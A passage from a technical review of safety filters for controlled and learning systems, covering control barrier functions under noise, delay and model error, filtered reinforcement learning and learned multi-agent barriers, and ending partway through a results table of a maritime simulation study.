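Here $Z$ contains the plans that satisfy the constraints, $x^+$ is the next state, $V$ is a quadratic Lyapunov function and $\rho$ is a number below 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the state is a single number with $x^+ = 0.9x+v$, where $v$ is the players' combined input, and let $V(x) = x^2$, $\bar x = 0$ and $\rho = 0.85$. If the state is 1 and the players' equilibrium gives $v = 0.3$, the next state would be 1.2 without the filter. The filter requires the next state to be at most $\sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.922$, so it lowers $v$ to about 0.022.

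The theorem is that the distance to $\bar x$ shrinks exponentially from every starting state:

$$\lVert x(t)-\bar x\rVert \le C\rho^{t/2}\,\lVert x(0)-\bar x\rVert$$

The constant $C$ depends only on the shape of $V$. The filter always has a solution because the players can use the constant inputs that correspond to the resting state. Under those inputs the system settles by itself, and the designer must choose a $\rho$ no stricter than the rate at which it settles. If the players' own equilibrium already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

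This proof requires linear dynamics that are stable without any input, quadratic costs, and a game in which the players' incentives guarantee a unique equilibrium in every state. Even the two robots on the line fail the stability requirement, because a robot with its motors off stays where it is instead of drifting to its goal.

The constraints in $Z$ apply only to inputs, so they can express a shared power limit, like the budget in the last section, but not a minimum distance between robots or a maximum temperature. Tatarenko and Bemporad leave state constraints to future work. Unlike an ordinary safety filter, theirs guarantees convergence but does not keep the system inside a safe set.

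Adding a barrier condition to the same program would not necessarily give both guarantees, because the two conditions can conflict, as they did for the single agent behind the disc. Tatarenko and Bemporad mention a method by Dimou, Fabiani and Bemporad (2026) that achieves stability under input and state constraints, but it changes the problem the players solve by putting the stability condition into the game itself.

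When the filter intervenes, the executed plan is usually no longer an equilibrium, so a player could gain by deviating from it. Tatarenko and Bemporad prove that this possible gain shrinks to zero as the system settles. At the beginning, however, a selfish player may have a reason to ignore the filter, and the guarantee holds only if every player complies.

They tested the filter in one simulation with three players, two state variables and limits on the players' combined inputs. At each of the first six steps, the equilibrium plans alone would have increased $V$, and the filter made corrections that shrank from 0.50 to 0.03. It changed nothing afterwards. The state was close to its resting point after 20 steps. The guarantee is much weaker than this result, because with the chosen $\rho$ of 0.9712 the bound on the distance from that point takes about 47 steps to halve.

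## Noise, delay, sampling and wrong models

The barrier theorem guarantees zero violations if the filter has an exact model, measures the state exactly and corrects the action continuously. No real system meets these conditions. Engineers can often calculate how much each unmet condition reduces safety and add a margin to compensate, but margins leave the policy fewer actions to choose from.

### Disturbances

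Suppose the warehouse robot's action is its velocity, and $h$ is its distance from a shelf beyond the required clearance. The gradient of $h$ then has length 1. The filter uses $\alpha(h) = 2h$, so it lets the robot's commanded velocity reduce $h$ at a rate of at most $2h$. A sloping floor now adds up to 0.2 m/s that the filter does not take into account:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -2h-0.2$$

At $h = 0$ the right-hand side is −0.2, so the robot can drift into the forbidden zone. At $h = -0.1$ it is zero, so $h$ cannot fall any further. The filter therefore keeps the robot in a set that extends 10 cm beyond the intended one. In general, if the disturbance is $w$ and $\alpha$ has slope $k$, the set extends $w/k$ beyond the intended one.

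Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a system input-to-state safe if a small disturbance can push it only slightly outside the safe set. The idea parallels input-to-state stability, in which a small disturbance has a small effect. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, derive such a result by using the fact that a barrier makes the safe set attract nearby states. They also show that a system starting in the original set stays there if the disturbance is zero at the set's edge and small enough just outside it. Tan and colleagues extend these robustness results to constraints that must be differentiated several times before the action appears.

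A valid barrier does not always limit the damage. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x+x^2u$$

with the constraint $x \le 2$. The action $u = 0$ is safe because $x$ shrinks towards zero. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the action when $x = 2$, the state starts to grow and reaches infinity in about 0.7 seconds. The disturbance enters through $x^2$, so it gets stronger the further the state strays. The action $u = -x^2$ counteracts it through the same factor, and the theory then guarantees that $x$ never exceeds 2.25.

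Their general method tightens the barrier condition to

$$\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha(h) \ge \varepsilon\lVert q\rVert^2$$

where $q = g^\top\nabla h$ is again the action's influence on the barrier. A disturbance of size $d$ in the action can lower $h$ at a rate of at most $\lVert q\rVert d$, and $\varepsilon\lVert q\rVert^2-\lVert q\rVert d$ is never less than $-d^2/(4\varepsilon)$. With $\alpha(h) = \lambda h$, the system therefore stays where $h \ge -d^2/(4\varepsilon\lambda)$. The designer can use this method without knowing $d$, and a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the possible excursion smaller.

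If the engineer knows that the disturbance never exceeds 0.2 m/s, a fixed margin restores the original safe set. The filter then limits the robot's approach speed to $2h-0.2$, which reaches zero at 10 cm, so on a level floor the robot stops 10 cm earlier than necessary.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses margins that shrink with distance from the edge. If the robot's margin were $0.2e^{-10h}$, the margin would still be 0.2 m/s at the edge, where the guarantee needs it, but close to zero half a metre away. On a level floor, the robot could then get within 5.7 cm of the edge.

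### Measurement errors

A filter tests the barrier condition at the measured state, which may differ from the true one. If the car that brakes at 5 m/s² is driving at 20 m/s but its speedometer reads 19 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 36.1 m, when the car needs 40 m. Braking fully from 36.1 m away, the car would still hit the wall at 6.2 m/s.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, correct for this. Let $\hat x$ be the estimated state and $\varepsilon$ the largest possible error in it. The filter then requires

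$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot\bigl(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\bigr)+\alpha(h(\hat x)) \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,\bigl(L_1+L_2+L_3\lVert u\rVert\bigr)$$

The Lipschitz constants of $\nabla h\cdot f$, $\alpha(h)$ and $q$ are $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. For the robot near the shelf, only $\alpha(h)$ depends on the state, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. A possible error of 5 cm in $\hat h$, the measured value of $h$, therefore lowers the speed limit by 0.1 m/s to $2(\hat h-0.05)$, which is the limit for a robot 5 cm closer to the shelf.

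In other systems the correction grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state also changes what the action does. A strong corrective action can then be riskier than a mild one. An admissible action exists if $\varepsilon < \lVert q\rVert/L_3$, which means the action's useful effect outweighs the uncertainty it adds, or if the system satisfies the condition with a margin when the action is zero. Both tests assume that actions have no upper limit.

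The term $\lVert u\rVert$ also turns the quadratic program into a harder type of convex problem, and Dean and colleagues say that existing proofs of Lipschitz continuity do not apply to it. They can restore Lipschitz continuity by penalising violations of the constraint instead of forbidding them, but then the filter no longer strictly enforces safety.

In a simulated test, a Segway had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits while its pitch reading was off by a constant 0.2. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter and stayed inside with the corrected one. The comparison shows only one trajectory for each filter, so it demonstrates the failure but gives little evidence of how often it would occur.

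### Sampling and delay

Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, its computer measures the state every 50 milliseconds, and each command takes effect 100 milliseconds later. If an obstacle appears just after a measurement, the robot travels 0.3 m in the 150 milliseconds before its motion can change. If two such robots approach each other, the gap between them shrinks by 0.6 m in that time.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate margins that keep a system safe between measurements. One of their methods bounds how far the state can move in one sampling period and how much this can change the barrier condition. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s can move 10 cm in 50 milliseconds, which changes the condition by 0.2 m/s. The filter subtracts this amount from the speed limit, so the robot stops 10 cm early. Breeden and colleagues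 call this lost distance the physical margin.

Another of their methods bounds how quickly the *rate of change* of $h$ can change. The robot's velocity is constant between commands, so this bound is zero and the robot needs no margin. The filter can allow a speed of $h/T$, where $T$ is the sampling period, and the robot then reaches the edge exactly at the next measurement. Breeden and colleagues prove that this method's margin is never more than half the first method's. In their simulations, a wheeled vehicle and a turning spacecraft used the new methods to complete missions that an earlier, more cautious margin had made impossible.

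*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead compares the current value of $h$ with its predicted value at the next measurement and adds a margin proportional to the sampling period. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that the system stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the action is small enough, which frequent sampling can ensure.

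Delay needs a different remedy, because frequent sampling does not shorten it. In the method of Kiss and colleagues, the controller stores commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. It uses them to predict the state in which a new command will take effect, and the filter checks the barrier condition at that state. If the prediction is exact, the predicted state evolves as if there were no delay. But the filter cannot change commands already sent. At 2 m/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds, the robot travels 20 cm before a new command takes effect, so it will hit a shelf that appears 15 cm ahead.

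The prediction also depends on knowing the delay. If the delay is really 120 milliseconds, the predicted position is wrong by 4 cm. Kiss and colleagues treat the effect of such errors as a bounded disturbance and add a margin for it. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) notes that a longer delay usually makes the prediction less accurate.

A steeper $\alpha$ reduces the loss to disturbances, but without a predictor, delay limits how steep it can be. The table shows each effect separately for a robot whose policy keeps proposing 2 m/s towards the shelf.

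| Filter | Excursion with a 0.2 m/s disturbance | Excursion with a 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha(h) = 2h$ | 10 cm | None |
| $\alpha(h) = 10h$ | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| $\alpha(h) = 20h$ | 1 cm | The robot oscillates and never settles |

In the last row, the delay makes the loop both unsafe and unstable. The oscillation persists whenever the slope of $\alpha$ is above about 15.7 per second, so an engineer who steepens $\alpha$ to resist disturbances can destabilise the loop.

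### Wrong models

Engineers can describe a model's error by its worst case. If a car's brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², a filter is safe throughout that range if it assumes 4 m/s². But at 20 m/s, a car whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² then keeps 10 m more stopping distance than it needs.

The worst-case error can be difficult to find. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* set the bound for its drone to the largest difference between the recorded states and the model's predictions. But a later flight may produce a larger error. If new errors follow the same distribution as 1,000 recorded ones, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the recorded maximum. A flight of 1,000 steps would then contain about one such error on average, although it would cause a violation only if the drone was close enough to a limit.

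A probabilistic bound allows for this by leaving a small chance of failure, which accumulates over a run, as in the guarantee for the distributed filter of Lederer and colleagues. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps are all safe is about 37%, and at 50 milliseconds per step those 1,000 steps take 50 seconds.

Learned bounds depend on how much data there is near the current state. Dean and colleagues use one for a model that estimates the state from camera images:

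$$\text{error} \le L\gamma+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples within a distance $\gamma$ of the current state, and $L$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the learning method. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound is 0.10 for 100 nearby examples and 0.15 for 25. With no nearby examples, there is no bound. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the filter can tolerate the least error. The safety proof needs an error bound at every state, so a low average error is not enough. Dean and colleagues say that machine-learning analyses often do not provide such a bound.

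They trained such a model on 800 labelled images of the simulated Segway. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set. The corrected filter, which assumed errors of up to 0.2, kept it inside even though the largest error was 0.201, which the guarantee did not cover. This was again a single run.

### Chattering

Sampling alone can make a filter chatter. The earlier robot with $\alpha(h) = 100h$ may drive at 2 m/s until it is 2 cm from the edge of the safe set. Suppose its computer updates the command every 50 milliseconds. At a distance of 3 cm the filter allows 2 m/s, and the robot covers 10 cm before the next update, which puts it 7 cm past the edge. The filter then requires a retreat at 7 m/s, but the motors can reach only 2 m/s, which returns the robot to 3 cm by the following update. The cycle repeats, and the robot spends 70% of its time outside the safe set.

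Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study another cause. In some states the action has no immediate effect on the barrier, so $q$ is zero. If such a state lies in the safe set, every action satisfies the barrier condition, and the filter passes the proposed action unchanged even if it is unsafe. In continuous time this might last only an instant, but a computer holds the action for a whole sampling period. The filter may then have to make a large correction, which can bring the system back to a state where $q$ is close to zero.

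In their simulation, the policy always proposed an action of −0.1. Although the filter updated the action every millisecond, its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04 near these states, and the system left the safe set.

They also flew a small quadrotor whose filter was supposed to stop it from hitting the floor. The policy kept reducing the thrust by 5% of the drone's weight. With the standard filter, the change in thrust alternated rapidly between −14% and +37% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set. Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies:

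- An extra term in the filter's objective favours a safe backup action when $q$ is small. The swings shrank to between −0.16% and 2% of the weight, and the drone stayed safe.
- Rotating the safe set moved the problematic states to where the policy was harmless. The drone did not chatter or violate the new set.
- Replacing the curved safe set with one bounded by five straight constraints removed the problematic states. The drone did not chatter. It briefly left the new, smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

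The last remedy removed a large part of the original safe set. All of these results come from individual flights. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) instead uses several barriers to keep the filter active and sets an upper limit on the sampling period.

Predictive filters also chatter if they minimise only the next correction. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* proposes a filter that simulates the policy several steps ahead and minimises a weighted sum of the corrections over those steps, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. The researchers tested the filter on a real drone whose policy directed it beyond its position and speed limits. The table gives averages over five flights.

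| Filter | Variation of the input (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Corrected steps out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| Next correction only | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Next correction, with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Corrections over 5 steps | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Corrections over 10 steps | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

The input here is the commanded position, and its variation is the norm of its rate of change over the whole flight. With the ten-step filter, the drone's oscillation near the limits fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often, but the total correction was smaller.

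Penalising every change of input was less effective and interfered with safe behaviour. In a cart-and-pole simulation, the penalty altered a rapid but safe movement that the other filters did not change.

Looking ten steps ahead increased the computing time in simulation by about 60%. The filter also needs to query the policy about future states, which is impossible if a person is flying the drone. The cart simulations started only from states where the one-step filter could already satisfy the constraints. They therefore show that longer horizons reduce chattering, but cannot show whether they also prevent violations that a one-step filter would allow.

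### What the margins cost

Margins for different errors add up. Suppose the robot near the shelf needs margins of 10 cm for disturbances, 5 cm for measurement error and 10 cm for sampling. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the 25 cm total lowers its speed limit from $2h$ to $2(h-0.25)$. If the policy proposes 1 m/s, the filter starts to intervene at 75 cm instead of 50 cm. The real drone kept well away from its position limits, partly because its filter had to allow for large model errors.

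Position errors in both robots of a pair affect the measured gap between them. If each position can be wrong by 5 cm, the gap can be wrong by 10 cm. A larger safety margin can cover this error, but it also makes it harder for the robots to get past each other. In simulations by Jankovic and Santillo, larger margins led to more gridlock under some policies.

Margins can also leave no admissible action. Suppose a robot drives between two shelves with 10 cm to spare on each side, and a disturbance can push it sideways at up to $w$ m/s. Let $y$ be its offset from the middle and $u$ its sideways velocity. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ and a margin of $w$ for each shelf, the filter requires

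$$-0.2-2y+w \ \le\ u\ \le\ 0.2-2y-w$$

At $w = 0.1$ the robot has a range of admissible velocities. At $w = 0.2$ the only admissible velocity is $u = -2y$, and above $0.2$ no velocity is admissible, wherever the robot is in the gap. Doubling the slope of $\alpha$ would allow disturbances of up to 0.4 m/s, but it would also make the filter more sensitive to delay.

Limits on the action can cause the same conflict. Kiss and colleagues let their filter adjust how fast the input changes, and they derive an exact test for whether a safety constraint and an input limit are compatible. Two constraints that can each be met alone conflict only if they push the adjustment in exactly opposite directions. For example, safety might require a car to increase its braking by at least 3 m/s² per second, while the brake limit allows an increase of at most 4. If the engineer adds a margin of 1 to each constraint,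 the increase must be at least 4 and at most 3, so the filter has no solution.

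## Measured violation rates when learned policies are filtered

A safety filter with an accurate model and a valid safe set should prevent every violation, whatever policy proposes the actions. Reinforcement learning is a hard test of this claim because the policy starts by proposing nearly random actions, many of them unsafe. Over repeated runs, called episodes, the policy receives a reward for each action and is updated to increase the total.

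Dalal and colleagues reported in 2018 that their projection, which they called a safety layer, prevented all violations in simulated tasks where reward penalties had not. The layer relied on a learned constraint model. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues count it among the methods with only probabilistic guarantees. The experiments in that paper use safe sets computed before training.

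### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues gave a single agent two tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task they computed a region that the system can stay in under any disturbance within known bounds. All the filters used this region, so differences between them come from how they change the action. The researchers tested projection, masking, and replacement, which is a form of gating whose fallback is a random admissible action. They tested each filter with five learning algorithms and ten training runs per algorithm.

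No filtered policy left the safe set, even at the start of training. The unfiltered policies violated the constraints during training, and some still did after their rewards had levelled off.

After training, policies that used two common algorithms, PPO and TD3, had a mean violation rate of 0.00 in 30 test episodes on the pendulum, with or without a filter. On this easy task, the filter was useful mainly while the policy was still learning.

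Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened least often, even though projection makes the smaller correction each time. A projected action usually lies on the border of the admissible set, and Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left a smaller admissible set at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any admissible actions remained, and small numerical errors could leave the optimisation without a solution. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on.

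The study did not test stability directly. The reward falls as the system moves away from its resting point, so a high reward is indirect evidence that the policy kept the system near that point. Both tasks are also favourable to a filter, because the goal lies in the middle of the safe set and there is no obstacle for the system to get stuck behind.

### Adding the filter after training or before it

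An engineer can train a policy in a simulator without the filter and add the filter only at deployment, or keep the filter in place throughout. Training without the filter lets the policy learn from its own violations, which do no harm in a simulator. But the policy doesn't learn to act with the filter in place, so it can get stuck at deployment, like the warehouse robot at the wide shelf.

If the robot trains with the filter, it earns nothing for standing at the shelf, so training favours policies that drive around it. Filtered training can therefore prevent traps that a filter added later would create, if the robot finds the detour. In the experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, filtered policies also earned more reward early in training and converged about as fast as unfiltered ones, or faster.

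However, the policy may come to depend on the filter. Because the filter makes unsafe proposals harmless, training does little to discourage them. One PPO variant on the pendulum learned from the actions executed after projection instead of those the policy had proposed. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, but corrected actions do not. In testing, the filter changed 76% of this policy's actions, and the policy's mean reward was −1.14, compared with −0.07 for the unfiltered policy. The violation rate was still 0.00.

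Krasowski and colleagues trained separate policies with and without filters, so their comparison mixes the filter's effect on behaviour with its effect on learning. Running the same trained policy with and without the filter would separate the two.

### Action aliasing

Action aliasing occurs when a filter replaces several different unsafe proposals with the same action, which removes information the learner could use to tell them apart. With a speed limit of 2 m/s, proposals of 2.1 and 30 m/s lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner gets no signal about which proposal was closer to the limit.

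Markgraf and colleagues describe which proposals a projection maps to the same action. On a straight edge of the admissible set, these are the proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge. For example, if a robot's eastward speed is limited to 2 m/s and its northward speed is unlimited, proposals of (3, 1) and (5, 1) both become (2, 1), while (3, 1.5) becomes (2, 1.5). The learner can still compare northward speeds but learns nothing about how far to lower the eastward one. If the northward speed is also limited to 2 m/s, proposals of (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both become (2, 2), and the learner loses the signal in both directions.

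The effect on training depends on where the engineer puts the filter. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict a proposal's total future reward, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic predicts the same reward for all aliased proposals, so the prediction has no slope towards the admissible set. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors may happen to create a useful slope.

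The filter can instead be part of the policy. The learner then has to differentiate through the projection, whose output doesn't change when the eastward proposal rises from 3 to 5 m/s, so the derivative in that direction is zero however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is inside the policy, and their experiments with TD3 mostly confirmed it. On a drone task, the average return (total reward per episode) was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with it in the policy. On a navigation task, the returns were −34 and −51. On the pendulum task, however, the filter did slightly better inside the policy.

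This difference disappears for some algorithms, such as A2C, which adds randomness to its actions and has a critic that predicts reward from the state alone. Markgraf and colleagues prove that under these conditions both arrangements produce identical updates at every training step.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert d-a\rVert^2$$

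Here $d$ is the proposed action, $a$ is the executed action and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $w = 1$, proposals of 2.1, 3 and 30 m/s receive penalties of 0.01, 1 and 784, so the learner can distinguish them again. The table gives average results for TD3 with the filter in the environment, both without a penalty and with the strongest penalty tested, $w = 2$. Returns closer to zero are better.

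| Task | Interventions without penalty | With penalty | Return without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Hold a drone in place | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Navigate around obstacles | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Control a building's heating and battery | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

The strong penalty improved the return only for the drone. In the building it eliminated interventions, but the policy performed worse, so a low intervention count alone is a poor measure of success. On the navigation task the best route passes close to obstacles, so discouraging proposals near the limit conflicts with the task. The results also varied widely between runs.

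Weaker penalties sometimes helped a lot. With A2C on the pendulum, a penalty of $w = 0.1$ reduced the average number of interventions from 170 to 1 and improved the return from −177 to −33.

If the filter is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing derivative. Markgraf and colleagues instead trained an additional critic that predicts future penalties from the unfiltered proposal. With this critic, or with a simpler term that penalises each correction directly, filtering inside the policy matched or beat filtering in the environment on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The study measured returns and interventions, not how many violations the filter prevented or whether the closed loop was stable.

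### Reaching the best safe performance under a filter

Aliasing can slow learning, but it need not lower the best performance a filtered policy can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove this for a perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Such a filter is least-restrictive, meaning it overrides an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. The replacement can be any admissible action, not just the closest.

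The proof compares two problems. In the first, a learner looks for the best policy among those that never leave the safe set. In the second, it can propose any action, but the filter checks each one. Any safe policy from the first problem works unchanged in the second, because the filter passes all of its actions. Conversely, any policy in the second problem executes only admissible actions, so it behaves like a safe policy from the first. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both.

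The same reasoning covers policies that are nearly optimal. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives

$$V(x)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(x)-\varepsilon$$

for every starting state $x$ in the safe set. $V$ is the expected return of the filtered policy and $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best expected return of any safe policy, with later rewards counting for less. Long training can thus approach the best safe performance even if the learner knows nothing about the filter, as long as the algorithm converges.

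The theorem assumes that:

- every episode starts inside the safe set,
- the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time,
- the rewards are bounded,
- the filter is perfect.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If a robot could safely drive at 2 m/s but its filter allows only 1.5, a 10 m trip takes 6.7 seconds instead of 5, and training cannot recover the difference. The margins that engineers add for noise, delay and model errors have this effect. The assumption of a fixed environment is also hard to meet in groups, because when several agents learn separately, each one's environment changes as the others change their behaviour. The theorem would still apply to a single learner that controls the whole group through a perfect joint filter.

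Oh and colleagues tested approximations of such a filter on a simulated car. In one task, the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. They trained a fallback policy and a safety estimate in the simulator, then used them in two filters. The value-based filter uses the estimate to decide whether to intervene. The rollout-based filter is a form of model predictive shielding, with a complete stop as the terminal safe state.

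The rollout-based filter had no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The value-based filter had some because its network's estimate was sometimes wrong, but it had fewer than either unfiltered method, SAC or CPO. SAC was also used to train the filtered policies, and without a filter its episodes ended after a violation. CPO keeps the expected number of violations within a budget.

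| Study | Task | Filter | Violations with filter | Violations without | Reward with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | Hold a drone in place, during training | Replacement, projection or masking | None | Some, even late in training | Highest with replacement |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Balance a pendulum, after training with PPO or TD3 | The same three | 0.00 | 0.00 | About equal in most variants |
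| Oh and colleagues | Drive to a goal, during training | Rollout-based | None | Most with CPO, then SAC | Matched SAC |
| Oh and colleagues | Follow a circle, during training | Rollout-based | None | Most with SAC, then CPO | Higher than both |

On the circle task, the filtered policy also learned much faster. High speed earns more reward there but brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered learner spends much of its time on runs that end in a violation. The filter made less difference on the goal task, where the car can often take a short route that avoids the obstacles anyway.

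These results agree with the theorem but do not fully test it, because neither filter is known to be perfectly permissive. The rollout-based filter also benefits from a simulator that matches the car's world, which a real car would lack. Oh and colleagues did not measure stability. A high return on the goal task suggests that the car usually arrived, but it is little evidence of how the car would respond to a disturbance.

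### Learning a filter for a crowd

A valid barrier is hard to write down for large groups, so some researchers train a neural network to supply one. One version, the control admissibility model, learns which actions are admissible in a given state. The controller then samples candidate actions and picks from those classified as admissible. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *GCBF+* that an admissible action is not guaranteed to exist, so the controller can have no action to choose, just as a quadratic program can have no solution.

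Their own method learns a barrier function on a graph. Each agent is a node, and edges connect it to the other agents within its sensing range. A graph neural network, which can process any number of neighbours, outputs a value of $h$ for each agent. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper, also divides the problem by neighbourhood and defines a group as safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe.

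This division allows training on a few agents and testing on many. Only a limited number of agents fit within one sensing range without colliding. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a barrier is valid for every neighbourhood up to that size, and all the agents satisfy its condition, a group of any size stays safe.

The method trains the barrier $h$ together with a policy. It simulates the current policy, then labels a state as safe if an agent avoids collisions for the next $T$ steps, and as unsafe if the agent has collided. Training pushes $h$ above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones, and pushes the policy towards actions that satisfy the barrier condition. The policy adds a learned correction to a nominal controller. At run time, each agent executes this policy without a separate filter to check its output.

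An earlier version was closer to an ordinary filter because it switched between the nominal controller and a learned safe controller. This switching led to deadlocks in some situations. In a crowded two-dimensional test with obstacles, fewer than about 20% of the earlier version's agents reached their goals without a collision, compared with more than 95% for the new version. The new version also accounts for motor limits, so the switching explains only part of this gap.

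### What happens as the crowd gets denser

Zhang and colleagues trained on 8 agents and tested on up to 1,024 in simulation. They report the share of agents that never collide (the safety rate) and the share that reach their goals. Each result averages 96 runs of 4,096 steps.

In their main test without obstacles, they kept the floor area constant and added agents. For simple two-dimensional robots, the densest case had 32 times as many agents per unit of area as the training runs. A randomly placed agent has on average less than one neighbour within sensing range in training and about 13 in that test. The table shows the results as the number of agents increased.

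| Method | Safety | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | Best of the methods in dense crowds | Falls |
| Equal-share barrier filter with a cautious setting, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Similar to GCBF+ | Low |
| Equal-share barrier filter that brakes fully when it has no solution | Close to 100% | Low |
| InforMARL, which penalises collisions in the reward | Drops sharply | Near 100% |
| Predictive control that assumes neighbours keep their speed | Low | Near 100% |

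The third row comes from a separate test on one type of robot. The researchers ran the equal-share filters and predictive control with up to 256 agents, but they could not run a central filter with more than 32 because it needed too much computation.

The two filters in the table were applied to the same kind of nominal controller, and both kept most agents safe but prevented many from arriving. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 gave the agents more freedom, but their motors reached their limits and the safety rate fell. These results are the clearest measurement in these studies of a filter that reduces violations but also reduces convergence.

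GCBF+ reduced this conflict but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its agents increasingly got stuck in deadlocks because the method relies on a nominal controller to move them towards their goals, and that controller cannot resolve deadlocks. InforMARL rewards agents for reaching their goals, so they can learn to leave the direct route to get past a deadlock, but they collided more often.

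GCBF+ had a safety rate of over 80% with more than 1,000 agents. That is a strong result for a policy trained on 8 agents, but at a rate of 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would have collided with something, which is too many for a warehouse to operate.

Crowding seems to matter more than the number of agents. In a test with up to 128 obstacles, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the floor for 1,024 agents until it was twice as crowded as in training, and more than 98% of the agents arrived without a collision. However, *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests because of known deadlocks.

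The share of agents that reach their goals directly measures convergence, which is one kind of stability, but it does not distinguish deadlock from slow progress. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether disturbances grow as they pass from agent to agent.

### Where the learned barrier loses its guarantee

The safety proof for GCBF+ applies only if the barrier is valid in every state, but training checks the barrier condition only in the states that the simulations visit. Verifying a neural network over all states is extremely hard computationally, and Zhang and colleagues say it may be impossible to verify that their method always keeps the system safe. The proof also requires every agent to follow the learned policy, so it does not cover a group with an uncooperative robot.

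The labels are another source of error, because an agent that avoids collisions for $T$ steps may still collide at step $T+1$. With $T = 4$, the safety rate dropped because the barrier classified some states as safe when the agents could no longer avoid a collision. With $T = 64$, all agents stayed safe in the same test and 98% reached their goals, but training was slower and the policy more cautious.

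In 32 hardware trials, six small drones controlled by GCBF+ swapped places without a collision. If the true collision rate were 9% per trial, 32 trials without a collision would still happen about one time in twenty.

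## A direct test: the Controlled Agentic AI Systems study

Most of the experiments in the last section measured violations but not stability. *Controlled Agentic AI Systems* set out to test both. Its author, Tymoteusz Miller of the University of Szczecin, hypothesises that a deterministic operator in the decision pipeline makes inadmissible states rarer "without inducing destabilizing effects". He posted a preprint in March 2026, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* published a peer-reviewed version in May. Both versions report the same results.

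### The filter and the simulation

Miller calls his safety filter a governance operator. It approves admissible proposals, repairs the others by projection, and falls back on a prepared action, such as stopping or loitering, if no action is admissible. His definition requires the executed action to lie in the admissible set for every state and proposal. No filter can meet this requirement when the admissible set is empty, which is when the fallback is supposed to act.

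Maritime traffic inspired the simulation. Several agents move in discrete time steps and have to avoid collisions, stay out of exclusion zones, respect the limits of their actuators, keep a minimum separation and share resources. Runs start from a mix of ordinary and high-risk encounters. Some policies were trained to imitate admissible actions, others by reinforcement learning. Miller does not give the number of agents or the length of a run.

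The Controlled Agentic AI Systems study compared no filter, gating and projection, with 30 runs for each configuration. The violation rate is the share of time steps in which the executed actions break at least one hard constraint. The study defines decision drift as the size of the correction but gives no units for it.

| Configuration | Violation rate (95% interval) | Mean correction (95% interval) |
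|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.000 (no variation) | 0 |
| Gating | 0.033 (0 to 0.100) | 10.37 (9.34 to 11.37) |
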